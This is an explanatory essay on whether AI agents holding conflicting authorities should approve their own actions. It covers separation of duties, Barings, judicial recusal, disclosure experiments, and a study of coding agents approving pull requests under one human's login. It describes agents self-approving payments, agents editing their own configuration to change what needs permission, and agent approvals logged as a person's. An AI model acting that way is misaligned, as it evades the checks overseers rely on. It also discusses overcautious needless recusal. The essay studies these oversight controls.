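# Should an AI agent refuse to approve its own actions when it holds conflicting authorities?

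## What does it mean for an AI agent to approve its own action?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts, as well as producing text. A company might give an agent a mailbox and a login to its purchasing software so that it can match invoices to orders and prepare the payments. The agent does this work for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principal" in much the same way, for the parties whose instructions a model should give weight to. Computer-security writers use the word more broadly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents within bounds, also counts agents and software services as principals. The narrower sense is more useful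 for deciding who may give an agent permission.

Organisations that handle money usually split the work between people so that someone else has a chance to catch one person's mistake or fraud. This rule, called separation of duties, prevents any single party from completing every step of a sensitive action. The University of Illinois' *Internal Controls*, a guide to purchasing roles, gives an example in which one employee requests purchases and another approves them. Accounts for AI agents do not always follow this split. An agent can have a login that lets it both prepare and approve payments, and it must then decide how to handle the payments it prepared itself.

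### Access and authority

Access is what an account can technically do, whether or not its holder has the right to do it. Authority is the right to do a kind of act, and only someone entitled to grant that right can give it. In most office work the two go together, so nobody needs separate words for them.

Access and authority were clearly different in a case that the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in August 1999. A credit analyst at American Express in Florida had authority to open the records of customers who owed the company money. The system also let her open accounts that nobody had assigned to her, and she passed details from them to co-conspirators, who used them to forge credit cards. The lower courts had followed an earlier decision based on a person's level of access to the computer. SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999)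 reports that the Lords rejected that reading of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (1990). Authority to see some records did not extend to other records of the same kind. The analyst knew that she had no authorisation for those accounts, and nobody entitled to give it had done so.

Writers on AI agents make the same distinction. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can write a valid order to a broker but isn't authorized to place one. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for a digital identity industry group, Bucci and Lu add that automated systems generate no authority of their own and have only what someone with the right to act has delegated to them.

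Bucci and Lu also explain why software blurs the distinction so easily. A credential can record that an account may perform a class of actions without recording the conditions and purposes that the person granting it had in mind. The approver role on an agent's account is one such credential. The settings page shows that the role is on, but not whether the person who enabled it meant it to cover payments that the agent had prepared.

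### Approval, and two things that resemble it

Approval is narrower than authority. It is a decision by someone with authority that one specific proposed action may go ahead. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agent software, says that an approval covers one exact effect and never a goal. In the slides' scheme, the agent first writes out the action it intends, with its targets, values and timing. A person then approves a digital fingerprint of that text. The approval lapses after fifteen minutes, or sooner if the details change. On this view, a principal who tells an agent to get the suppliers paid by Friday has given it a task but has not yet approved any payment.

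Self-approval is approval of an action by the same decision-maker that proposed or prepared it. The definition speaks of decision-makers because accounts are a poor guide. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for controlling which documents AI agents may draw on, has a formal version of the rule. If α(v) is the author of a version v, then whoever moves v from draft to published must satisfy

principal ≠ α(v).

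Even a designated reviewer cannot approve a version they wrote. But the check for this compares identities, so an agent with two accounts, each registered as a separate principal, would pass it while making both decisions. The case is harder when one instance of a model proposes an action and another instance approves it, where an instance is one running copy with its own conversation and memory. A control needs an independent approver, one that the proposer does not control and that does not make largely the same errors, and a different login guarantees neither condition.

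An agent can also bypass an approver without approving anything itself, by changing which actions need permission. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which runs coding agents for scientists, lets an agent edit files in the user's workflow and data directories freely but makes it ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. It requires this partly because an edit to the agent's own configuration could change what the agent needs permission for.

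A party has conflicting authorities when it holds two powers that a control should assign to different parties. The conflict comes from how somebody set up the accounts, and holding both powers is not misconduct. A conflict of interest exists when another interest or role could distort a party's judgement in a decision that others rely on. A purchasing agent may well have both problems, since its task is to get invoices paid and approving them is the quickest way to finish. It would have conflicting authorities even if its judgement were flawless.

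None of this applies to self-review, which is checking or judging one's own work. Before it submits a payment, an agent can compare the bank details with the supplier's record, add up the invoice again and look for a duplicate. Nobody objects to this, and Askell and Carlsmith encourage it, asking the model to draft a response, criticise the draft as an expert evaluator would, and revise. An agent that approves its own payment may run exactly the same checks, but other people treat the result differently. A payment that the agent has only checked still needs somebody's decision, while one it has approved is sent. An auditor who later finds the approval on file will reasonably suppose that a second party looked at the payment.

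Acting where no approval is required is also not self-approval. *Why procurement governance matters*, from commercetools, describes an arrangement for business buyers in which an employee can spend up to a limit alone, and someone with more authority must approve anything above it. *PegasusAI Studio* lets agents read logs and query documentation without asking. ContextNest has an ungoverned mode in which one author writes and publishes in a single step. In all of these, the organisation has decided in advance that a second decision is not worth having, and nobody reading the record would think one had been made. An agent that orders £40 of printer paper under a £500 limit therefore has no approval to give or refuse.

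### One payment, four cases

Suppose a purchasing agent prepares an £18,000 payment to a supplier. The payment system releases the money only after an account with the approver role approves it, and the agent's account has that role. As far as the agent can tell, the invoice is genuine. In every case below, the agent has this same access and can pay the supplier with one more call to the system.

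| Case | Company policy | Permission to self-approve | Does the agent have authority to approve this payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A second party must approve, though the software does not enforce this | None | No |
| B | Silent on whether the preparer may also approve | None | Unclear |
| C | A second party must approve, unless the finance director waives the rule | The finance director, knowing of the conflict, lets the agent approve its own payments | Yes |
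| D | The same as in C | A manager with no right to waive the rule gives the same permission | No, though the agent may not know it |

Case A will be familiar to auditors. In *When Your AI Procurement Agent Goes Rogue* (Nanda), a consultant recalls a buyer who both created service orders and confirmed that the goods had arrived. Everyone in the room knew this was a gap in the controls, and the audit flagged it, but the practice continued. An agent in the buyer's place might not even get flagged, because the report that lists conflicting roles may not count the agent as a user. This is one adviser's recollection and doesn't show how common the problem is. The obvious remedy is to make the software enforce the policy, as ContextNest does at the interface where a document's status changes, so that a faulty or malicious client program cannot skip the check. With a control like that in place,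 the agent's disposition hardly matters unless it has a second account.

In case C, the finance director, who knows of the conflict and is entitled to waive the rule, gives the agent informed permission to self-approve. She has widened the agent's authority, but she has not approved the £18,000 payment. If she had reviewed and approved this payment herself, she would have been the second approver, which would have solved the problem. Her entitlement to waive the rule also depends on what the policy allows, and seniority alone is not enough. *2-10. Separation of Duties*, part of the US Defense Department's rules for its purchase cards, lets a short-staffed unit apply through named officials for a waiver of some separations. It also lists combinations that no such waiver can permit, including having the same person act as the cardholder who buys and the billing official who checks the purchases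 for one account. If the company had copied that rule, case C could not arise.

The manager in case D may be sincere, and may be the person who gives the agent its work every morning, but neither fact lets the manager pass on a power the manager does not have. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, consent to an act on a computer counts only if it comes from a person who has responsibility for the computer and is entitled to decide whether the act may be done. The statute deals with computer offences and would not settle a dispute over a company's payment policy, but the principle that consent must come from someone entitled to give it still applies. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), an operator (a business that builds a product on the model) can let its users adjust the model's behaviour only as far as the operator itself could.

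### What the agent can do about it

The agent has five possible responses, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Approve. The agent releases the £18,000 and does not mention that it also prepared the payment.
2. Approve and disclose. It releases the money and tells its principal, or notes on the payment record, that one agent did both jobs. Somebody can now catch an error, though perhaps only after the supplier has been paid.
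3. Pass the approval to someone else. It sends the prepared payment to another approver, with the invoice and the reason for the handover.
4. Recuse itself. It declines the approving role for this payment, whether or not a replacement is at hand, and carries on with the rest of the task. The payment sits there, prepared and unapproved, while the agent reports the gap and turns to the next invoice.
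5. Refuse the whole task. It stops preparing payments as well.

The third response works only if the other approver is independent. If the agent starts a subagent, tells it what to check and treats its yes as approval, it has passed the decision to something it directs. The fifth response seems excessive in all four cases, since nobody disputes the agent's right to prepare payments. Askell and Carlsmith prefer a model to raise concerns before it takes on a task, because a half-finished job can do more harm than one never begun. For the purchasing agent, that means pointing out its double role when it gets the job rather than on the day the invoice is due.

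Bucci and Lu doubt that an automated delegate can choose among such responses. They write that a human delegate can interpret an ambiguous instruction, ask about it or decline, whereas automated systems act as far as their rules permit. That description fits a payment script, but a language-model agent can read the policy, see that it has been given both roles and stop. It therefore has a choice, even if it often chooses badly.

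Hardly anyone would defend approval in case A, where a rule exists and the agent has no permission to depart from it. The dispute is mainly about the other three cases.

In case B, the answer depends on how to interpret the lack of a stated limit on the agent's approver role. On one reading, the agent may approve its own payment because nobody ruled that out. On the other, whoever assigned the role meant it for other people's payments and never considered the agent's own. The American Express case gives the second reading some support, since authority over some items did not extend to all items of the same kind. But the analyst in that case knew she was exceeding her authority, and nobody has told the agent that it would be exceeding its own. The omission may even be deliberate. The University of Illinois says it needs at least three people to keep its purchasing and asset roles separate,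 and many small firms can't spare that many. Advice on what to do when unsure also conflicts. Bucci and Lu want an automated process to suspend the action and send it to a human when policy gives an uncertain answer, while Askell and Carlsmith consider it a fault for a model to check in more than a simple task requires.

In case C, the formal position favours approval. A recusal there is a needless recusal, meaning one made when the agent was properly authorised to approve. Bucci and Lu would go further and have organisations define in advance when a delegate may decline, because refusing also has consequences. But the director's permission, however proper, does not provide a second check on the invoice. Anyone who still wants the agent to recuse itself has to show that the missing check matters more than the delay and the overruled instruction.

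Case D is difficult because the agent may be unable to tell it from case C. The two messages might be identical word for word, and the only difference is whether the sender has the authority to give permission. Zhou and Zhang observe that what an agent learns while it works can inform a decision without granting any authority. A manager's assurance that self-approval is fine is only information of this kind until something else establishes the manager's right to give it. If the company keeps a list of who may waive which rule, and the agent can read it, the agent can quickly check. Many companies will have no such list, or will not have shown it to the agent. The agent then has to either take the manager's word, and sometimes release money on an invalid permission, or question the permission, and sometimes hold up a payment that the finance director had properly allowed.

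## Why do institutions stop people approving their own work, and when do they allow it?

The reasons for banning self-approval help to decide when a finance director can safely waive the ban. Judges, accountants and computer-security engineers have each developed a version of it, the oldest of which is a rule for courts.

### The rule in law, accounting and computing

Lawyers know this rule by the Latin maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, which means "no one may be judge in their own cause". Orth (2023) quotes a form of it from the *Corpus Juris Civilis*, the sixth-century compilation of Roman law. English judges applied it to a professional body in *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610). The London College of Physicians had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence, and it kept half of every such fine. Chief Justice Edward Coke held that the College's officers could not be both judges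 and parties.

The US Constitution addresses a similar worry about impeachment. The vice-president normally chairs the Senate but would become president if the Senate convicted the president, so the chief justice chairs that trial. Amar (2026) collects speeches from the 1868 trial of Andrew Johnson in which senators explained the clause this way. They argued that its spirit also applied to Benjamin Wade, the senator next in line for the presidency, but Wade still voted, and he voted to convict.

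The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes an ethics code for the profession, warns of a "self-review threat". This is the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement, their own or a colleague's, when they rely on it in later work. For example, a firm that values a client's buildings and later audits the client's accounts has to assess its own valuation. The code lists self-interest as a separate threat, so an auditor with nothing to gain can still face a self-review threat.

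Since late 2022 the code has barred firms from selling an audit client any service that might create a self-review threat if the public has a large stake in that client, as it does in a listed company. With other clients, a firm may use safeguards instead, such as a reviewer who had no part in the valuation.

*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) traces the idea in computing to 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made "separation of privilege" one of eight principles for protecting information in computers. They credited R. Needham with the observation that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. If different people hold the keys, no single accident or betrayal can open the lock.

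In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the bookkeepers' version of the rule into computing. Specialists met that October to discuss the paper, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from NIST, the US government's standards agency. Clark and Wilson cared less about secrecy than about whether the data in a system matched the actual goods and money. They split each process into steps and gave each step to a different person. Only approved programs could change the protected data, and anyone who certified such a program could not run it. Otherwise, someone could certify a payment program with a security flaw and then exploit it. Simon and Zurko noted that the model did not record who had certified what, so the administrator had to remember.

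Current US guidance has two separate controls, both in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Under control AC-5, on separation of duties, an organisation must identify which duties need to be kept separate and set up its accounts to match. Because one person's conflicting powers may be in different systems, NIST advises checking all the systems together. Control AC-3(2), on dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve certain commands before they run. A company could satisfy AC-3(2) for large transfers and still fail AC-5 elsewhere. A purchasing agent with both the preparer and approver roles fails AC-5 as soon as it gets its login, whatever it does with the £18,000 invoice.

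### Barings

The standard example of what can go wrong is Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, which collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson had joined its Singapore futures business in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades.

Leeson was authorised to exploit small price differences between the futures exchanges in Singapore and Osaka, a low-risk job that should have left Barings with little exposure to the market as a whole. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that he instead bet, without authority, on Japanese share and bond prices, then altered the records of the trades and put the losses in secret accounts. Trading firms ordinarily have someone outside the trader's control compare the trades he reports with the exchange's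 records, but in Singapore Leeson was responsible for that comparison himself.

Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that July that the hidden loss had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. After the collapse it stood at £827 million (Hansard, 1995). Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, compared with recorded capital of about £350 million.

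Barings' internal auditors recommended in August 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, and The Independent reported that they wanted him to stop supervising the accounts immediately. The bank did not follow the recommendation. Leeson's loss was still smaller than the bank's capital at the end of that year, so a new back-office manager who found it in the autumn might have saved the bank.

Other checks besides splitting the two jobs could have stopped Leeson. London sent the money for his losses without independently checking his requests. Barings' managers appeared to be lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral, and they did not ask why. The outside auditor in Singapore judged the controls there satisfactory, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with the lack of any separation. The inquiry could not establish whether Leeson acted alone,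 because legal obstacles kept it from evidence in Singapore. The case therefore can't show how much separation of duties achieves by itself, though it does show how long a false record can last when the person hiding losses also keeps the books.

### Four reasons for a second party

Security writers most often justify separation of duties as a way to prevent fraud. An employee who can both create and approve purchase orders can invent a supplier and keep the money. If different people do the two jobs, Simon and Zurko note, the thief needs an accomplice, and recruiting one risks exposure. Suppose one employee in a hundred would steal. The chance that an employee who controls the whole process is a thief is then one in a hundred, while the chance that a preparer and a randomly chosen approver are both thieves is one in ten thousand. The second figure holds only if thieves can't choose their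 partners. Clark and Wilson suggested picking the people for each task at random for this reason, and NIST suggests rotating them.

A separate approver also catches honest mistakes. If a preparer gets a fraction *e* of payments wrong and an approver catches a fraction *c* of those errors, then a fraction *e*(1 − *c*) of payments go out wrong. With *e* at 2% and *c* at 80%, the company pays four wrong invoices in a thousand instead of twenty. People can catch some of their own mistakes, but someone who misunderstood the contract when preparing the payment will probably misunderstand it again when checking. An approver who approves everything without checking catches no errors, and one who shares the preparer's misunderstanding catches none of the errors it causes.

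Self-interest can also distort the judgement of people who are neither dishonest nor careless. Esenberg's *If You Speak Up, Must You Stand Down* cites Moses's warning to judges in Deuteronomy that a gift blinds the eyes of the wise. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), a coal executive had spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to West Virginia's highest court. Benjamin examined his own motives, found no bias, and cast a deciding vote to overturn a $50 million verdict against the executive's company. The US Supreme Court did not dispute his account of his motives, but held that he should have stood aside because the risk of bias was too high by any objective measure. *Perceptions of Justice* (Bassett and Perschbacher, 2014) points out that this intervention was unusual, since judges are almost always the first and often the last to rule on their own impartiality. An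 AI purchasing agent that decides for itself whether to recuse is in the same position, though only experiments can show whether language models favour their own work.

The remaining reason is that people who were not there need to be able to trust the decision. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling by Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won. The judges said that nobody supposed the shares had influenced him, but they wanted the public to be able to rely on a court's judgment without having to look into the judge's character. Daly's *Administrative Law Values III* quotes a similar account, which says that independence secures tribunals' impartiality both in the minds of their members and in the public's perception. Likewise, an auditor who reads a payment record two years later can't reconstruct how carefully an agent checked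 the invoice, but can see whether a second party approved it.

Only this last reason would still apply if the approver were honest, unbiased and always right. A measure that addresses one of the other three may do nothing for another. A close friend of the preparer may be excellent at spotting arithmetic errors but useless against fraud. An unannounced audit can deter a thief but comes too late to stop a payment to the wrong account.

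### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

A company that wants separation has to decide what to forbid. It can stop people from ever holding both roles, using both at once, or using both on the same order. Simon and Zurko collected the versions then in use and added one of their own. In the table, *u* is a person, *o* is one purchase order, and *T* is the set of actions that complete a task, here creating and approving an order.

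| Form | Condition | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Creators ∩ Approvers = ∅ (nobody belongs to both roles) | Approvers can never create an order, even one for a colleague to approve |
| Simple dynamic | At every time *t*, *u* is active in at most one of the two roles | *u* can create an order on Monday and approve it on Tuesday |
| Object-based | *u* may act on *o* only if *u* has never acted on *o* before | It blocks harmless second steps on the same order |
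| Operational | *T* ⊄ *P*(*u*), where *P*(*u*) is everything *u*'s roles permit | Nobody can hold every power in the task, even to use them on different orders |
| History-based | *T* ⊄ *H*(*u*, *o*), where *H*(*u*, *o*) is everything *u* has done to *o* | It needs a complete log of who did what |

Static separation is the easiest to enforce, because the software only has to compare two lists of names when somebody assigns a role. Simon and Zurko considered it unrealistic, because people in organisations often have good reasons to hold both roles. It can also fail when people change jobs. An employee who orders goods in March and moves to the payments team in April can pay for the March order without holding both roles at once.

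History-based separation, the version that Simon and Zurko named, comes closest to what most companies want. Employees may create orders and approve orders, but not approve the ones they created. The definition needs care when a task has more than two steps. If *T* is {create, approve, ship}, one person could create and approve an order and still satisfy the condition, provided that a colleague ships it. Simon and Zurko's sample rule for purchase orders avoids this by dealing with approval directly:

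*u* may approve *o* only if some *v* ≠ *u* has created *o*.

An agent that recuses itself is applying this rule to its own actions. The purchasing agent can still approve payments that its human colleagues prepared, but it declines to approve those it prepared itself. Under static separation, it would never have had the approver role, so it would have no need to recuse itself.

Every version assumes that the system can identify *u*. Simon and Zurko's software, Adage, let administrators group all of one user's accounts so that a rule could apply to the person. It could not verify that the group was complete, so administrators had to check that by other means. Simon and Zurko also worried about malicious programs that would approve orders through a person's login without the person knowing, so they let a company require the user to confirm each use of a powerful role. An AI agent working through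 an employee's login would cause the same problem without malice, because the log would show the employee's approval of an order the employee might never have seen.

### Consent, necessity and small offices

Even the strictest of these traditions make exceptions, the most familiar being consent. The American Law Institute, a private body that summarises US common law, sets out the conditions in section 8.06 of its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). "Agency" here means acting for someone else, as an estate agent acts for a seller. A representative may do something that would otherwise breach the duty of loyalty, such as buying the seller's house, if the person they act for consents. But the representative must act in good faith, disclose the facts that would matter to that person's judgement, and deal fairly. The consent must also cover a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction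 that the relationship could be expected to involve.

A finance director comes close to meeting those conditions by telling the purchasing agent that it may approve supplier payments it has prepared, provided the director understands what this involves. Someone who ticked the approver box during set-up without thinking about the agent's own payments does not meet them.

The duty of loyalty protects the principal, so the principal can waive it. Courts are less willing to let the parties to a case waive a judge's conflict, since other people also rely on the result. Under US federal law the parties can, after full disclosure, accept a judge whose impartiality someone might reasonably question, but they cannot waive the more serious conflicts that the statute lists, such as a financial interest in the case. The US Defense Department's purchase-card rules divide conflicts in a similar way and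 list combinations that no waiver can permit. A company's owner may likewise be free to risk their own money on an unchecked payment, but the lenders and auditors who read the accounts have not agreed to this. Whether a principal's consent should be enough to let an AI agent approve its own actions depends partly on whose protection the principal is waiving.

Under the rule of necessity, a judge with a stake in a case may hear it if otherwise nobody could. The Supreme Court applied the rule in *United States v. Will* (1980), in which a group of federal judges sued over laws Congress had passed to block their pay rises. Every judge who could have heard the case had a stake in it. The Court traced the rule to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge his own case because there was no provision for appointing anyone else. The justices ruled for the judges on two of the four years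 in dispute and against them on the other two.

Necessity is a narrow excuse, and a purchasing agent could seldom use it because the company nearly always has someone else who could check the invoice, even if that person has gone home for the evening. Emergencies are different. NIST warns organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. If nobody can shut a leaking valve until a second approver wakes up, the control may do more harm than the errors it prevents.

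Judges have also argued that stepping aside can be a failure of duty. In 1972 the Supreme Court dismissed *Laird v. Tatum*, a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilians, by five votes to four, with Justice William Rehnquist in the majority. The challengers then asked him to withdraw because he had discussed the case before a Senate subcommittee as a Justice Department official. He refused, writing in a memorandum that a judge who is not disqualified has a duty to hear the case that is as strong as a disqualified judge's duty to step aside. No substitute can replace an absent justice, and a tied vote leaves the lower court's ruling in place without settling the law for anyone else.

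He was right about the drawback of recusal, but his argument also favoured the side he had voted for. Had Rehnquist withdrawn, the tie would have left the challengers' lower-court victory in place. In 1974 Congress changed the law to require federal judges to withdraw whenever their impartiality might reasonably be questioned, which weakened the duty to sit in close cases. The dispute continued, and Flanagan (2007), in *Scalia, Hamdan and the Principles of Subject Matter Recusal*, examines a later case in which a justice sat despite earlier public comments, and finds that the old maxims fit awkwardly with the settled practice of constitutional courts.

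Small organisations often don't have enough people to separate duties. The US Government Accountability Office, whose standards cover federal agencies, tells managers with too few staff to design other controls against the same risks, which auditors call compensating controls. In a firm with one bookkeeper, the owner might open the bank statements personally, check the list of new suppliers each month, and make the bookkeeper take a fortnight's holiday while someone else does the job.

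Some sharing of roles is also compatible with good control. Nash and Poland studied a widely used commercial device for authorising financial transactions and judged that it enforced a sensible policy, even though it did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules. As Simon and Zurko describe it, clerks entered the transactions, and each one needed approval from two officers from separate groups. A manager chose the officers for the day, but the device's documentation suggested that in a small company the manager could also serve as an officer. This would remove the separation between choosing approvers and being one, but each transaction would still need approval from two people.

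Most compensating controls detect problems only after they happen. That is tolerable if the company could recover the payment or afford to lose it. But for a large transfer to a new account abroad, next month's review of the bank statement would come too late to get the money back.

### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

Disclosure is the easiest substitute for a second party. An agent could approve a payment it had prepared and add a note that it had done both. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure in some form. The hope is that people who know about a conflict will allow for it.

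Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested that hope with jars of coins. Some participants estimated how much money was in each of six jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate estimates. Each had an adviser who could examine the jars closely and knew that each jar held between $10 and $30. In one condition, the advisers also earned more when the estimates were accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimates were high, and the estimators learned this in only one of them.

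Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they had no conflict, about $20 when they had a hidden conflict, and about $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, and they cut about $6 from the advice instead of about $3. That didn't offset the $4 increase in the advice, so their final estimates still rose from about $17 to about $18. When advisers had no conflict, the final estimates were about $14.

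Cain and his colleagues suggested two causes. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect from clients, and they may feel morally free to do so once they have given a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), their follow-up, examined both mechanisms. It also found that, after disclosure, people discounted biased advice more adequately when they also saw unbiased advice from a second adviser.

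Other experiments have produced results more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge the disagreement but argue that these results often depend on making it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, so readers may want to discount this argument a little. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins and let advisers build reputations. They too concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and added that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

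How far this applies to an AI agent is uncertain. The advisers in these studies wanted money, and an agent may not respond to disclosing a conflict as a paid student does. Disclosure is also less useful if the agent approves a payment first, because the money has already been sent, whereas the estimators were warned before they decided. The agent's note still corrects the record for a later auditor.

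### Impartiality as one value among several

Under all these exceptions, self-judgement is a regrettable departure from the rule. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, disputes that premise and calls the maxim "a misleading half-truth". He argues that public law routinely makes officials the judges of their own powers, and that it often should. Members of Congress set their own pay, and each chamber rules on disputed elections to its own seats. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed a Wisconsin medical board to investigate a doctor and then rule on the charges against him.

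Vermeule thinks these arrangements make sense because impartiality has drawbacks. A second body costs money and takes time. It may know less about the subject than the officials it replaces, as a panel of outsiders would know less medicine than the board. Anyone else who set legislators' pay would gain power over the legislature. And officials who must hand every decision to others may do less of their job. A sensible designer would therefore look for the right amount of impartiality, which may not be the maximum. A company could reason the same way about whether an agent that orders printer paper all day should approve its own orders.

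Some of his examples involve bodies near the top of a system, where there may be no suitable outsider to take over the decision. Any outsider who set the pay of members of Congress would gain power over Congress. An accounts department, by contrast, has a finance director and usually an auditor. The lack of an outsider doesn't explain the medical board, which had courts above it. But a doctor who loses before the board can appeal to those courts, so a second party can still review the decision later. A supplier payment has no appeal stage unless the company creates one.

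*Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law*, a post on the legal blog Take Care that disagrees with Vermeule, considers whether a president who believes he is innocent may shut down an investigation into his own conduct. The president might be deluding himself, but the post focuses on how outsiders can trust his decision. Even if he is right, he can't persuade anyone who doesn't already believe him, because he has closed the inquiry that could have cleared him. Vermeule could accept this and count lost trust among the drawbacks of letting people judge their own conduct. The objection would then change the balance in particular cases without defeating his method, and it would matter most where strangers will rely on the decision.

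Vermeule's method is also limited in scope, because he writes about rulemakers who weigh impartiality against other goods when they design an institution. A finance director does this by considering the delay, the sums and the error rate before letting the agent approve its own orders under £500. An agent that finds an approver role on its account and decides that speed matters more than a second opinion is not in the rulemaker's position. It would also be judging its own cause, because it would be deciding how much checking its own work needs.

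## What happens when agents write, approve and merge changes?

Software companies often require a second person to approve each change to their code, much as accounts departments do with payments. Agents now write many of those changes, and in some companies they also approve changes. Anthropic (2026) reported that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes per change, reviewing one day's changes in September would take more than 625 people working eight hours each.

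### How a pull request works

Developers keep the official version of a program on a main branch and do their work on copies of it. To propose a change, a developer opens a pull request, a page that shows the changed lines and lets colleagues comment on them. A colleague can approve the request, and then someone merges it, which adds the change to the main branch. For the purchasing agent, opening a pull request would be like preparing a payment, and merging it would be like releasing the money.

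GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, can enforce the approval step. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an administrator can block merges into a branch until enough reviewers have approved the request and certain automatic tests have passed. The administrator can also have GitHub cancel an approval if the code changes afterwards. By default, these restrictions do not apply to administrators. Administrators can choose to count approvals from GitHub's own AI reviewer as well as from people, an option the company announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

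### One login for a person and his agents

The most detailed evidence on agents in this process comes from *Who Approved This?*, in which Manji (2026) examined the records of Bashi AI, the London startup where he is technical lead. Its software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a company's controls, because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents. Under SOC 2, companies are expected to authorise, test and approve their changes, but a second reviewer is not prescribed. Bashi AI chose to offer approvals by someone other than the change's author as its evidence.

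The engineering team was Manji and two engineers, and all three used agents. Manji ran many sessions ("instances" in earlier sections) of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at once. Some of his sessions wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged the changes.

None of these agents had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used his login, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the review rule. That rule required approval from an account other than the author's, so it had the same form as Simon and Zurko's rule for purchase orders, but with accounts in place of people. Manji's sessions could not approve changes they had opened through his account, but they could approve anything from an engineer's account, including work by the engineer's agents.

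### Matching approvals to transcripts

Manji studied all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. A program that updates outside software components had opened 63 of them. He linked 657 of the others to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a note naming an agent as co-author. He inferred the other 428 because they came from his own account, where agent sessions did nearly all the work. He could test this inference for 342 requests, and the transcripts contained a session's command to open 330 of them.

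GitHub's records showed the account, the version of the code and the time for each approval, but not whether it came from Manji or from a session using his login. So he searched the saved transcripts for every command that would approve or merge a pull request, and matched each one to the event that followed it on GitHub. He allowed ten minutes between a direct command and the event, and four hours for scripts that waited for tests to finish. When he checked 15 approvals and 15 merges by hand, he found one wrong match, a merge that a later agent command had performed. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the surviving ones begin on 14 September, but they cover the whole period in which the team worked under the review rule.

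He also checked whether each merge had complied with the rule. A merge of version *h* at time *t* passed if it met two conditions:

- Before *t*, an account other than the author's had approved *h*, and that approval still stood.
- The latest run of the required tests on *h* to start before *t* had also finished successfully before *t*.

Manji calculated this from the records, so he could find merges that happened while the rule was off. The results below exclude the component updates.

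| Period in 2026 | How the rule applied | Merges | Merges that met both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | Administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | The team worked under the rule but suspended it for some merges | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October | The rule stayed on | 273 | 267 (98%) |

The failures in the setup period broke no rule, since the company had not yet adopted the control. Of the 18 failures in the transition period, 14 received an approval only after the merge and four never received one. Four of the 18 also lacked a passing test, but a script that read the wrong status had logged them as passing. In the enforced period, the six failures were all merges between working branches, which the rule did not cover. All 263 merges into the main branch met both conditions.

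Pull requests took longer to merge under the rule. The median time from opening to merging was 1 hour in the setup period and nearly 22 hours in the two later periods combined. Manji does not attribute the increase to the rule, because the team's tests, merging routine and workload all changed in the same few weeks.

### Approvals that nobody can attribute

Those 263 merges look as if a two-person control worked, but in 57 of them one agent had helped build the change and another had submitted the approval, while GitHub's record showed two people. An engineer's account approved 192 of the 263, and Manji's sessions had opened 185 of those 192. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted it. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it for the engineer.

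The pattern was the same throughout the transition and enforced periods, which Manji calls the gated phase. His account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests in that time, and sessions submitted all 86 approvals.

The agents were following the workflow Manji intended. A session would examine an engineer's change, check that the tests had passed, and approve it through Manji's account. Sometimes Manji had already decided to accept the change and the session only passed on his decision, so he was the approver even though the session issued the command. At other times he left the decision to a session that he had told to look for faults. He kept no record of which approvals were his decisions and which were the session's, and GitHub had nowhere to record the difference.

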